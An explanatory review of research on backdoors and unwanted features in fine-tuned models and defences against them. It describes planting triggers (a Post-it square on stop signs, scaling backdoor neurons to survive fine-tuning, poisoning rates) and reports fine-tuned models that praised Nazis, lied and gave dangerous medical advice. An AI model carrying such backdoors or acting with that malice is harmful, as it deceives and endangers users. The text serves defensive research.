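# Removing unwanted features and backdoors when fine-tuning pretrained models

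## How a fine-tuned model comes to carry features nobody wants

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, called the base model, usually on far fewer examples and for a narrower purpose. A base model can contain behaviour that its next user does not want, and the new training examples can add more. An unwanted feature is an internal pattern that causes such behaviour, whether somebody planted it or training produced it by accident. The most studied kind is the backdoor, or trojan, which is a link that an attacker plants between a trigger in the input (a word, a phrase, a patch of pixels) and a behaviour of the attacker's choosing. Some researchers try to keep unwanted features out during fine-tuning, while others try to remove them from a model that already has them. A measure that helps with one of these tasks can defeat the other.

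### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right one. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the training program repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A weight that doesn't affect the loss on any training example has a gradient of zero and so doesn't change, which matters a good deal for backdoors.

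Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained weights, on perhaps a few thousand questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. People fine-tune because it takes much less computation than training from scratch. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration of backdoors in modern image classifiers, compares weeks of computation on many graphics processors for training from scratch with a few hours on one for fine-tuning. Starting from other people's weights is now common practice. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants did so.

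Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights for every task, which is a burden with the largest models. The usual way to avoid this is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it, so that a layer with input x computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is very small. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. For a single 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, which matches the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 4 adjusts about 98,000.

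LoRA's low rank limits how a model can change, but it doesn't guarantee any protection against backdoors. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights W₀ unchanged, so anything unwanted in them remains, and its effect is hidden only if the added product BA happens to cancel it. BA can also introduce a new backdoor. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used LoRA to plant the backdoors for their main experiments on language models in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*.

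### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activation by its weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron (a unit of the layer) is either active or dormant on a given input. In a road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues backdoored, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

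Features in a language model seldom have a single, easily identified location, so researchers look for a direction in activation space along which a feature grows stronger or weaker. They usually find it by subtraction. Kim and colleagues average the activations over responses that show a behaviour, then subtract the average over a comparison group to get δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The length of any new activation along δ then measures how strongly the feature is present. Because δ also includes everything else that differs between the two groups, how well it isolates the feature depends on which groups are compared.

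### Inherited features and learned ones

*BadNets* still has the clearest demonstration of an inherited feature. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of American road signs after adding a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to some of the training images. The network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered images. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

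The researchers then adapted a backdoored network for American traffic signs to Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the three layers above them from scratch on clean data, which contained neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour. The resulting network reached 74.9% accuracy on ordinary images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a comparison network fine-tuned from a clean American one. With the trigger in the picture, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, while the comparison network's was 70.2%. Multiplying the input weights of the backdoor neurons by 20 before release lowered the Swedish network's accuracy to 68.3% without the trigger and 45.1% with it. Keeping the convolutional layers fixed somewhat favours the attacker, since those layers held the backdoor neurons, but it was a popular way to fine-tune an image model at the time.

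Unwanted features can also come from the fine-tuning data, even if the base model is sound. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest user who unknowingly includes poisoned examples in a training set, as well as attackers who upload a backdoored model to a public repository or plant documents on the web for developers to collect. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. A rate of 10% was enough to implant a backdoor in the handwritten-digit experiments of *BadNets*. The rate can be far smaller for language models, because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with model size, according to work that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite.

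A model can acquire unwanted features without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes natural backdoors, which are triggers that work on networks nobody has tampered with. One class of them remained just as effective after a standard removal method was applied. Fine-tuning data can also introduce unwanted behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on the discovery that GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign the model.

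### What a defender has, and how to measure success

The defender is whoever tries to repair or protect the model. Dunnett and colleagues, who study image classifiers, assume that the defender has the model's weights and a small set of clean data but no triggered examples. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies text generators that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It similarly assumes that the defender can inspect every weight and internal state but does not know the trigger, the poisoned examples or the behaviour they were meant to teach. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who aim just to detect a backdoor and recover its trigger, need only the model files.

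Other methods assume more. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) objects that some defences may require an external clean model, and that another works only if the defender knows which part of the model's behaviour the attacker targeted. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger, but don't assume access to the original clean model or the training data. Such assumptions can determine the result of a comparison, because a method that is given the trigger should beat one that has to guess it. Any defender can keep a frozen copy of the base model, but it is a clean reference only if the base model was clean.

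The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. For attacks where any wrong answer will do, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, instead used one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones. Nearly every study reports ASR first, but a low ASR does not prove that a backdoor is gone. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and a drop in it shows how much a defence has harmed the model's normal performance.

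KL divergence can detect many small changes in a model's answers that leave its accuracy unchanged. It measures how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's, and is zero when they are identical. It is the sum, over every possible output i, of P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)), where P and Q are the two models' probabilities. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and fine-tuning changes both to 0.5. With natural logarithms and the base model as P, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. With the fine-tuned model as P, it is about 0.51, so a reported figure means little unless the order is clear. Kim and colleagues average the divergence over every token of the responses to clean prompts, with the backdoored model as P and the repaired one as Q.

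### A toy example with one trigger weight

Many of the methods that keep unwanted features out, and some that take them out, add a term to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss measures errors on the training examples. The penalty measures another quantity that the defender wants to keep small, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. A distance penalty grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) compares two simple choices. Ordinary weight decay penalises ½‖w‖², half the squared size of the weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. The paper's alternative, L²-SP, penalises ½‖w − w⁰‖², which pulls every weight towards its starting value w⁰.

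The difference is plain in a toy spam filter with a linear score, w·x + v·t. Here x describes the ordinary content of a message, and t is a single bit that equals 1 if the message contains the trigger phrase and 0 otherwise. An attacker has trained the filter so that v, the weight on the trigger bit, is large enough to let any spam through. A new user now fine-tunes it on clean messages. The gradient for v on each message is the error multiplied by t, and t is 0 in all of them. Three treatments give three results:

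- Plain training leaves v exactly as it was, however long it runs.
- Weight decay with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies v by 0.999 at every step. After 1,000 steps about 37% of it remains, and after 5,000 less than 1%.
- A penalty on distance from the poisoned start has zero slope at the start. The clean loss has none either, so v stays whole, and if anything did disturb it the penalty would draw it back.

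Li, Grandvalet and Davoine designed their penalty to preserve what a network learned in pretraining, and it does so whether that is useful knowledge or a response to a backdoor trigger.

Now reverse the case. The base model is clean, v starts at 0, and the poison is in the fine-tuning data, where a share p of the messages carries the trigger and the attacker's labels. Let the loss be half the squared error, let the rest of the model be right already, and let v = 1 be the full size at which it fits the poisoned labels exactly. The loss as a function of v is then ½p(v − 1)² + ½λv². Its slope, p(v − 1) + λv, is zero at

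v = p/(p + λ).

The clean starting value of v is 0, so weight decay and the distance penalty are equivalent for this weight, and both now help the defender.

| Share p of examples with the feature | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

With λ = 0.1, a trigger that occurs in one message out of a hundred reaches about 9% of its full size, while a feature that occurs in every message reaches 91%. With λ = 0, the formula gives 100% for any p above zero, provided that training runs long enough. This fits the finding that a modest number of poisoned examples can be enough to implant a backdoor in ordinary training. Stopping early acts much like a penalty. After 1,000 steps of plain training at a learning rate of 0.01, the one-in-a-hundred trigger has reached 9.5% of its full size.

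The value of p/(p + λ) does not depend on whether the feature is malicious, so a genuine sign of fraud that occurs in 1% of messages also ends up at 9%. This is the basic trade-off of the approach. Weight decay in the first half of the example has the same drawback, because it shrinks rare but useful weights along with the trigger weight. Something similar happens on real tasks. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L²-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on image collections unlike ImageNet, the photographs the base model was trained on.

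The filter's classification changes when the score crosses a threshold, so a small push is enough to change it for messages already near the threshold. The ASR therefore need not be 9% when the push is 9% of its full size.

A defender who knows the trigger phrase can insert it into a share p of the clean messages and keep their correct labels. The trigger weight then has a gradient, and plain training drives the weight to zero. With a penalty of strength λ on distance from the poisoned starting weights, the trigger weight still falls to λ/(p + λ) of its original size, or 17% for p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

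### Where real networks depart from the toy

In a real network, features share weights, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor that no clean example activates. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three backdoored networks on clean data. They expected fine-tuning to be a weak defense because neurons that are dormant on clean inputs get no gradient. The attack success rate fell only from 99.1% to 92.1% on road signs and from 77% to 43.5% on spoken digits. But it fell from 100% to zero on faces, which dormancy alone cannot explain.

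The same researchers built a version of the attack that forces clean and backdoor behaviour onto the same neurons, so fine-tuning on clean data should also change the backdoor. For road signs, fine-tuning worked far better than before, lowering ASR from 89.9% to 41.9%. For spoken digits, it worked slightly worse than before, lowering ASR from 78% to 52%. Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor that shares neurons with clean behaviour, but it may not remove it.

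*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) is more hopeful. It proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data brings a poisoned model as close as one likes to the clean solution, and that heavier poisoning takes longer to undo. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction of weight space. The toy's clean loss is flat along the trigger weight, so the theorem does not cover that case. In experiments beyond the theorem's scope, the researchers backdoored small image classifiers with three attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. The backdoors all faded over 15 rounds of clean fine-tuning on images whose angle or colour shifted a little each time. But training also used weight decay, which would have shrunk even a trigger weight that the clean data did not affect, so the clean data and the weight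 decay may both have contributed to the fading.

Clean fine-tuning works inconsistently on language models. Kim and colleagues tested it against six attacks on each of two models with about 4 billion parameters, and the mean attack success rate fell from about 99% to 69% on one and 65% on the other. The standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, so the outcome depended heavily on the attack. Some backdoors may be as separate from the rest of the network as the trigger weight in the toy example. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, what the network has learned about the trigger can be separated in weight space from its clean knowledge.

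Regularization can also strengthen an unwanted feature, unlike in the second half of the toy example, where a penalty shrinks whatever the data teach. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model, instructed to love cats, write sequences of numbers that never mentioned cats. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on those sequences. After training on 25,800 sequences, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time with full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA, the most restrictive kind. Students with high-rank LoRA barely picked up the preference from 10,000 sequences, but acquired it strongly when the researchers added a weight penalty. The researchers reported each configuration at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the figures are closer to a worst case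 than to what a typical user would see.

They tentatively suggest that restrictions of this kind favour simple solutions, and that a single hidden preference is a simple explanation for thousands of slightly skewed number sequences. The toy model partly supports this. A bias that leaves a faint trace in every example has a p near 1, so a penalty preserves it while reducing the quirks of individual sequences. But because each feature in the toy model has its own weight, a penalty can never strengthen the bias. The jump from 3% to 87% must therefore come from the way features share weights in a real network.

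## Keeping a model close to its original weights or features

Researchers first used distance penalties to make fine-tuning more accurate and to limit what a model forgets. Later attempts to keep unwanted features out of a model build on two of these penalties, L²-SP (2018), which measures how far the weights have moved, and LDIFS (2023), which measures how far the activations have moved.

### L²-SP

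A new task usually needs a new final layer, which has no pretrained values to stay close to. Li and colleagues, who introduced L²-SP, therefore split the penalty in two:

(α/2)‖w_S − w_S⁰‖² + (β/2)‖w_N‖²

Here w_S stands for the inherited weights, w_S⁰ for their pretrained values, and w_N for the new layer's weights, which get ordinary weight decay. The penalty adds less than 1% to the computation of a training step. Compared with applying weight decay to all the weights, it raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on photographs of indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds.

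L²-SP also reduced forgetting. The researchers put the original final layer back on each fine-tuned network and tested the network on its original task. The base model for indoor scenes was 54.7% accurate on its original task. Fine-tuning with weight decay lowered that accuracy by 24.1 points, compared with 5.3 points for L²-SP.

An approximation in the paper's appendix explains where the weights end up. Suppose the new task's loss is a quadratic bowl, and let h be its curvature along one of the bowl's axes. Along that axis, the weights settle at

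h/(h + α) × (the new task's optimum) + α/(h + α) × (the pretrained value).

The spam filter's p/(p + λ) was a case of this, with the share of poisoned messages as the curvature.

### Equal distances, unequal changes

L²-SP treats every weight alike, but some weights affect a network's output far more than others. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, computes y = a × b × x and starts at a = 10 and b = 0.1, so that y = x.

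| a | b | Distance from the start | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.05 | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same penalty, though one changes the output by 1% and the other doubles it. The last row has a penalty about 8,000 times as large but leaves the output unchanged.

Large networks can also have different weights but compute the same thing. Many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) points out that multiplying the weights before this step by a constant doesn't change what the network computes. It also notes that a model can behave differently even when its L²-SP penalty is small.

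Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measured how far an image classifier's weights and outputs moved during training. For most of training, larger weight changes between one pass through the data and the next went with smaller output changes. Distance from the initial weights, which is closer to what L²-SP uses, was a better guide to the change in outputs. The two rose together, but the ratio between them shifted during training.

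### LDIFS and concept forgetting

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed measuring the distance in activations instead. LDIFS stands for "ℓ₂ distance in feature space", and its loss is

task loss + λ × (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_θ(xᵢ) − Φ_θ₀(xᵢ)‖²

where θ₀ is the frozen base model, θ the model in training and x₁ to x_N the fine-tuning images. Φ(x) joins the activations from five points spread evenly through the network. The researchers divide each of the five by its length first. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 cos φ, where φ is the angle between them, so the penalty depends on how far each activation has turned and ignores any change in its overall size. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and settled on 10.

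They tested it on CLIP ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that OpenAI pretrained on 400 million captioned images. Nobody can list everything such a model knows, so they estimated forgetting with a linear probe. This is a simple linear classifier that one trains on the features of an image encoder while the encoder itself stays fixed. Concept forgetting on a task is then a negative value of

Δ = probe accuracy after fine-tuning − probe accuracy before,

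for a task that was not the target of the fine-tuning. The probe has an advantage over CLIP's own method of classifying, which compares an image with the text of each class name. Fine-tuning the image encoder alone can break the match with the text encoder, and the accuracy of that method would then fall even if the image features were still good.

The ten tasks covered car models, textures, satellite images (two sets), German traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, ImageNet and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on each in turn and measured Δ on most of the others. The six existing methods they tested were plain fine-tuning and L²-SP, each with the final layer initialized from either the class names or a linear probe, and two versions of FLYP, which also trains the text encoder. One version keeps CLIP's original image-and-caption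 loss, and the other uses the ordinary classification loss. The table gives means over the ten target tasks, calculated from their figures.

| Method | Start of final layer | Accuracy on target task | Mean Δ on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP, caption loss | – | 92.19% | −5.10 |
| FLYP, classification loss | – | 91.74% | −3.86 |
| Plain fine-tuning | class names | 91.90% | −4.37 |
| Plain fine-tuning | linear probe | 91.55% | −2.59 |
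| L²-SP | class names | 90.79% | −1.56 |
| L²-SP | linear probe | 90.69% | +0.29 |
| LDIFS | class names | 91.99% | +0.53 |
| LDIFS | linear probe | 91.66% | +0.86 |

Whether the final layer started from class names or a linear probe, LDIFS forgot less than L²-SP and was about a point more accurate on the target task, where it matched plain fine-tuning. However, comparing plain fine-tuning from class names (−4.37) with LDIFS from a linear probe (+0.86) overstates the effect of the penalty by 1.8 points, because the probe start brings that much improvement without any penalty. Each figure also comes from a single training run per task, so the half-point gap between L²-SP and LDIFS with the probe start is weaker evidence than the two-point gap with the class-name start.

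The results behind these means vary widely between tasks. Fine-tuning on house numbers harmed performance on other tasks the most. Plain fine-tuning from class names reached 97.3% on house numbers but lost 11.1 points on other tasks. With the probe start, L²-SP reached 96.5% and lost 2.1 points, while LDIFS reached 97.0% and lost 0.3. After fine-tuning on car models, L²-SP did better on other tasks, gaining 0.5 points while LDIFS lost 0.2.

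As intended, LDIFS let the weights move further from the base model's than L²-SP did, but kept the features closer. This held even for kinds of images that were not in the fine-tuning set. When a model was fine-tuned on satellite images, its features for traffic signs and everyday photographs also stayed close to the original, so the method needs only the new task's data.

LDIFS also reduced forgetting when one model was fine-tuned on three tasks in a row. After training on house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then satellite images, the model's accuracy on house numbers had dropped by 7.1 points with plain fine-tuning, 4.5 with L²-SP and 0.4 with LDIFS. Larger models forgot less under every method. LDIFS did not always eliminate forgetting. A masked autoencoder, which is pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, still lost 0.9 points with LDIFS after fine-tuning on ImageNet, compared with 5.1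 with plain fine-tuning.

### Why the last layer was not enough

Comparing only the final features would take less computation, and these are the features the classifier uses. Mukhoti and colleagues tried this on one of the satellite sets and found that it preserved other tasks much less well. The distance over all five points had not stayed small, so the earlier layers had drifted while the penalty held the last one in place.

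The likely reason is that the penalty acts only on the fine-tuning images. Earlier layers can change a great deal if later layers cancel the change on satellite photographs, but nothing ensures that they also cancel it on handwritten digits. In the two-weight network, similarly, b can rise tenfold without changing the final output if a falls tenfold. Penalising the intermediate activations prevents most of these changes. Mukhoti and colleagues do not settle which layers hold which concepts, and chose their five points for even spacing and to save memory.

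Even distance in features is an imperfect measure of what a model has kept. In *Proxy-FDA*, Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) argue that holding every activation near its old position is too strict. Their penalty instead preserves neighbourhoods, so that images with similar features in the base model still have similar features after fine-tuning. It also adds synthetic features to make up for small datasets. Over the same ten tasks, the method reached a mean accuracy of 91.82% and a mean Δ of +1.54, and took 17% more training time than plain fine-tuning. On satellite images, it moved features further from the base model's than LDIFS did but caused less forgetting.

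### When the base model suits the task badly

Staying close to the base model helps only if a good solution lies nearby. *Towards Making Deep Transfer Learning Never Hurt* (2019) describes how the gradient of the penalty for moving away from the base model can pull the weights in a direction that raises the task loss. The paper adjusts each step so that the penalty no longer does this.

In *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021) compared L²-SP with weight decay on four tasks, starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet. L²-SP raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.5% on Caltech-256, the dataset most like ImageNet. It lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 94.4% on car models and from 93.8% to 93.3% on aircraft models. On textures, which they chose because they were very different from ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 77.3%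 to 78.3%.

The texture result suggests that what matters is how well the inherited features suit the task, regardless of what the images look like. A simple classifier on fixed ImageNet features outperformed a whole network trained from scratch by 7.8 points on textures, but did worse by more than 28 points on cars and aircraft. Plested and colleagues recommend using this comparison to decide whether to use L²-SP. They also found that applying the penalty only to the lower layers brought accuracy on aircraft back to 93.9%.

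These losses are small, and they do not all replicate. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* tuned both penalties equally and found that L²-SP had lower error on six of seven tasks, including cars, and slightly higher error on aircraft (13.3% against 13.0%). It lowered error by nearly three points on dogs, but by about half a point or less on birds, cars and flowers. On dogs, the weights moved well away from their starting values early in training and then stayed there, so closeness to those values may not explain the gain. The penalty also keeps the overall size of the weights stable, which affects the effective size of each update.

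The harm is clearer in the CLIP experiments. On German traffic signs, with the probe start, plain fine-tuning reached 98.5% accuracy and L²-SP reached 95.0%, more than tripling the error rate. CLIP's original features gave only 86.7% on this task, so the model had a lot to learn. LDIFS reached 97.8%.

### Closeness preserves faults as well

Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that biases and undesirable behaviours in the base model can pass into the fine-tuned one, and Huang and colleagues warn that their method could amplify such biases. Neither group measured these effects or poisoned any fine-tuning data. The CLIP results therefore show only that distance penalties retain old features. The formulas imply that the penalties also limit new features, and researchers later tested LDIFS for this purpose on language models.

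Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested whether images altered to fool a base model also fool models fine-tuned from it. They altered the images without using the fine-tuned models, then measured the share of images each model had classified correctly before the alteration but got wrong afterward. On indoor scenes, this share was 55% after plain fine-tuning, 67% with L²-SP, 80% with a feature penalty much like LDIFS, and 7% for a network trained from scratch. Across five tasks, the feature penalty always made the model easier to fool than plain fine-tuning did, and L²-SP did so on four. Training from scratch avoided the problem, but accuracy on unaltered indoor scenes was 60% instead of 75%. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show how these methods would affect a backdoor.

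In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a base model on the result and fine-tuned it on clean images for other tasks. The square still caused errors after fine-tuning, and more of them when only the final layer could change than when every layer could. To counter this, they put the square on random fine-tuning images from all classes. This removed the effect when the whole network could change, but some of it remained when the inherited layers were frozen.

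L²-SP amounts to freezing the inherited layers when α is infinitely large, and to training the whole network freely when α is zero. Salman and colleagues did not test the values in between, but a stronger penalty would presumably leave more of the planted feature in place. Distance penalties thus discourage new features and preserve inherited ones, including any backdoor in the base model.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning set could remove biases that a model had inherited, often with little effect on its performance. But such a correction moves the weights away from their original values, and a distance penalty resists that movement. For this reason, one later defence for poisoned image classifiers rewards distance from the original weights.

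## Safeguards during training on data that causes broad misbehaviour

Distance penalties should work best when the base model is sound and the problem is in the fine-tuning data. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested two such penalties and three other safeguards in that situation. Their training data caused emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. LDIFS, one of the distance penalties, made almost no difference to this misalignment. The other four safeguards reduced it, but most had drawbacks.

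### From insecure code to general malice

The original experiment used 6,000 Python exercises in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Fine-tuning on secure code written for the same requests had no such effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also had no such effect on the standard test questions when the user had asked for the code for teaching. The code itself therefore can't be the whole cause, and the assistant's implied intentions seem to matter too.

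Researchers have not settled why the behaviour spreads so far. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, argue that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment because it takes a smaller change in the weights and is a more stable solution. If so, a plain penalty on weight changes could favour general misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that superficial properties of the data can distort the results. Response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

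### The design of the comparison

Kaczér and colleagues take the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models over the internet with their own data but controls the training itself. They used LoRA of rank 32 on two open models with prior safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used four harmful datasets: the insecure code, and subtly bad advice on law, medicine and security. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples.

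Each fine-tuned model then answered 24 general questions (eight, each in three formats). GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

The models also answered held-out questions from the domain of their training data. The researchers wanted the harmful answers to persist on these questions, as a sign that the safeguard had not stopped the model from learning the customer's task. A user who wants no bad legal advice at all would want those answers to disappear.

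To measure the effect on harmless learning, they used three more tasks:

- OpSwap, a set of arithmetic exercises that redefine the operators. Tier 0 keeps the usual meanings, tier 1 swaps plus and times, and tiers 2 and 3 change more.
- FoQA, which asks questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they used for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

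### Two penalties on change

The KL penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the model in training and those of the original model, measured on the customer's own examples. It is added to the task loss. With LoRA, this takes little extra memory, because running the input again with the small addition BA switched off gives the original model's probabilities. The main experiments used λ = 0.1.

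For LDIFS, the researchers compared the two models' activations at every fifth layer and every token. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 1 and reported results for the largest.

### Adding the bad direction during training

A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait. To find one for "evil", Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer a set of questions under an instruction to be evil and again under an instruction to be helpful. They kept only the answers that followed their instruction, then subtracted the average activation for the helpful answers from the average for the evil ones. Subtracting this vector from a fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text can suppress the trait. Preventive steering instead adds α times the vector to the activations at one layer throughout fine-tuning and omits it once the model is deployed.

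Adding an evil vector to a model while training it on evil answers can prevent the training from making the model itself more evil, as a small example shows. Let c be the amount of the evil direction that the model's weights supply, starting at 0, and suppose the training answers fit best when the total amount is m. With a loss of ½(c − m)², training raises c to m. Adding a fixed amount α through the vector changes the loss to ½(c + α − m)², whose slope in c is c + α − m. If α equals m, the slope starts at zero and c stays at 0. If α is larger than m, training pushes c below 0. Only c remains when the vector is removed after training.

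Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using openly evil training answers. They computed the cosine between the persona vector and the activation change that would reduce the loss. It was +0.012 without steering, so training strengthened the trait, and −0.021 with steering at a strength of 2. The model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil after training without steering and 33.3 after training with it. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place.

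But the reversed push is only part of the explanation. In the small example, the model learns nothing when the slope is zero. Yet when Grant and colleagues removed the component of the gradient along the persona vector, without steering, the model still scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 in an ordinary run of the same length. Training can evidently produce the trait in other ways.

Preventive steering can also weaken a trait that the model already has, whereas a penalty on distance from that model would preserve it. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be evil and then trained it further on the same kind of data. Its evil score ended 61 points lower with steering than without it.

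### Inoculation prompting

Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), introduced a similar method that needs no access to activations. The trainer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is deployed. Kaczér and colleagues used the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant."

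Tan and colleagues illustrated the method with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 to do both. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, though still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so the examples put less pressure on the model to learn to speak Spanish in general.

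Grant and colleagues' measurements fit that account. Evil instructions lowered the average loss on evil training answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral ones raised it to 3.83. But steering at a strength of 2 raised the loss to 3.97, so the account does not explain why steering works. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicit a behaviour more strongly before training usually prevent it better when used during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case used a model that had not learned to follow instructions.

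The method can also stop a backdoor from forming. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure-code examples that contained a trigger with 6,000 secure ones that did not. They added an instruction describing an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token. This largely disabled the trigger, although the instruction did not specify which token and the trainer did not need to know which examples were poisoned. Calling the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger worked much less well, so the trainer still has to guess the kind of attack.

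### Choosing safe examples by their perplexity gap

The last safeguard mixes harmless examples into the customer's data. In its simplest form, which Kaczér and colleagues call Interleaving, the examples are a random sample from WildGuardMix, a public collection of instructions and answers. In the main experiments, these examples made the dataset 5% larger.

Many harmless answers do little to oppose misalignment, because a misaligned model would give them too. The researchers therefore looked for answers that an aligned model predicts well and a misaligned model predicts badly. Perplexity measures this. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when a model gives the text a high probability. Their selection takes four steps:

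1. Fine-tune several models on known harmful datasets, leaving out the one under test.
2. Compute the average loss per token of each candidate answer under the aligned model, L₀, and under the misaligned models, L₁, averaged over those models.
3. Score the candidate by (L₁ − L₀)/(L₀ + ε), where the small constant ε stops answers with an unusually low L₀ from dominating the ranking.
4. Take the highest-scoring candidates, leaving out refusals.

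Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 0.5 and 1.0 scores 1, while one with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 scores 0.25. The last step drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words. This matters because many of the top candidates were refusals of harmful requests, and training on those made the models' answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues call the complete method Interleaving++.

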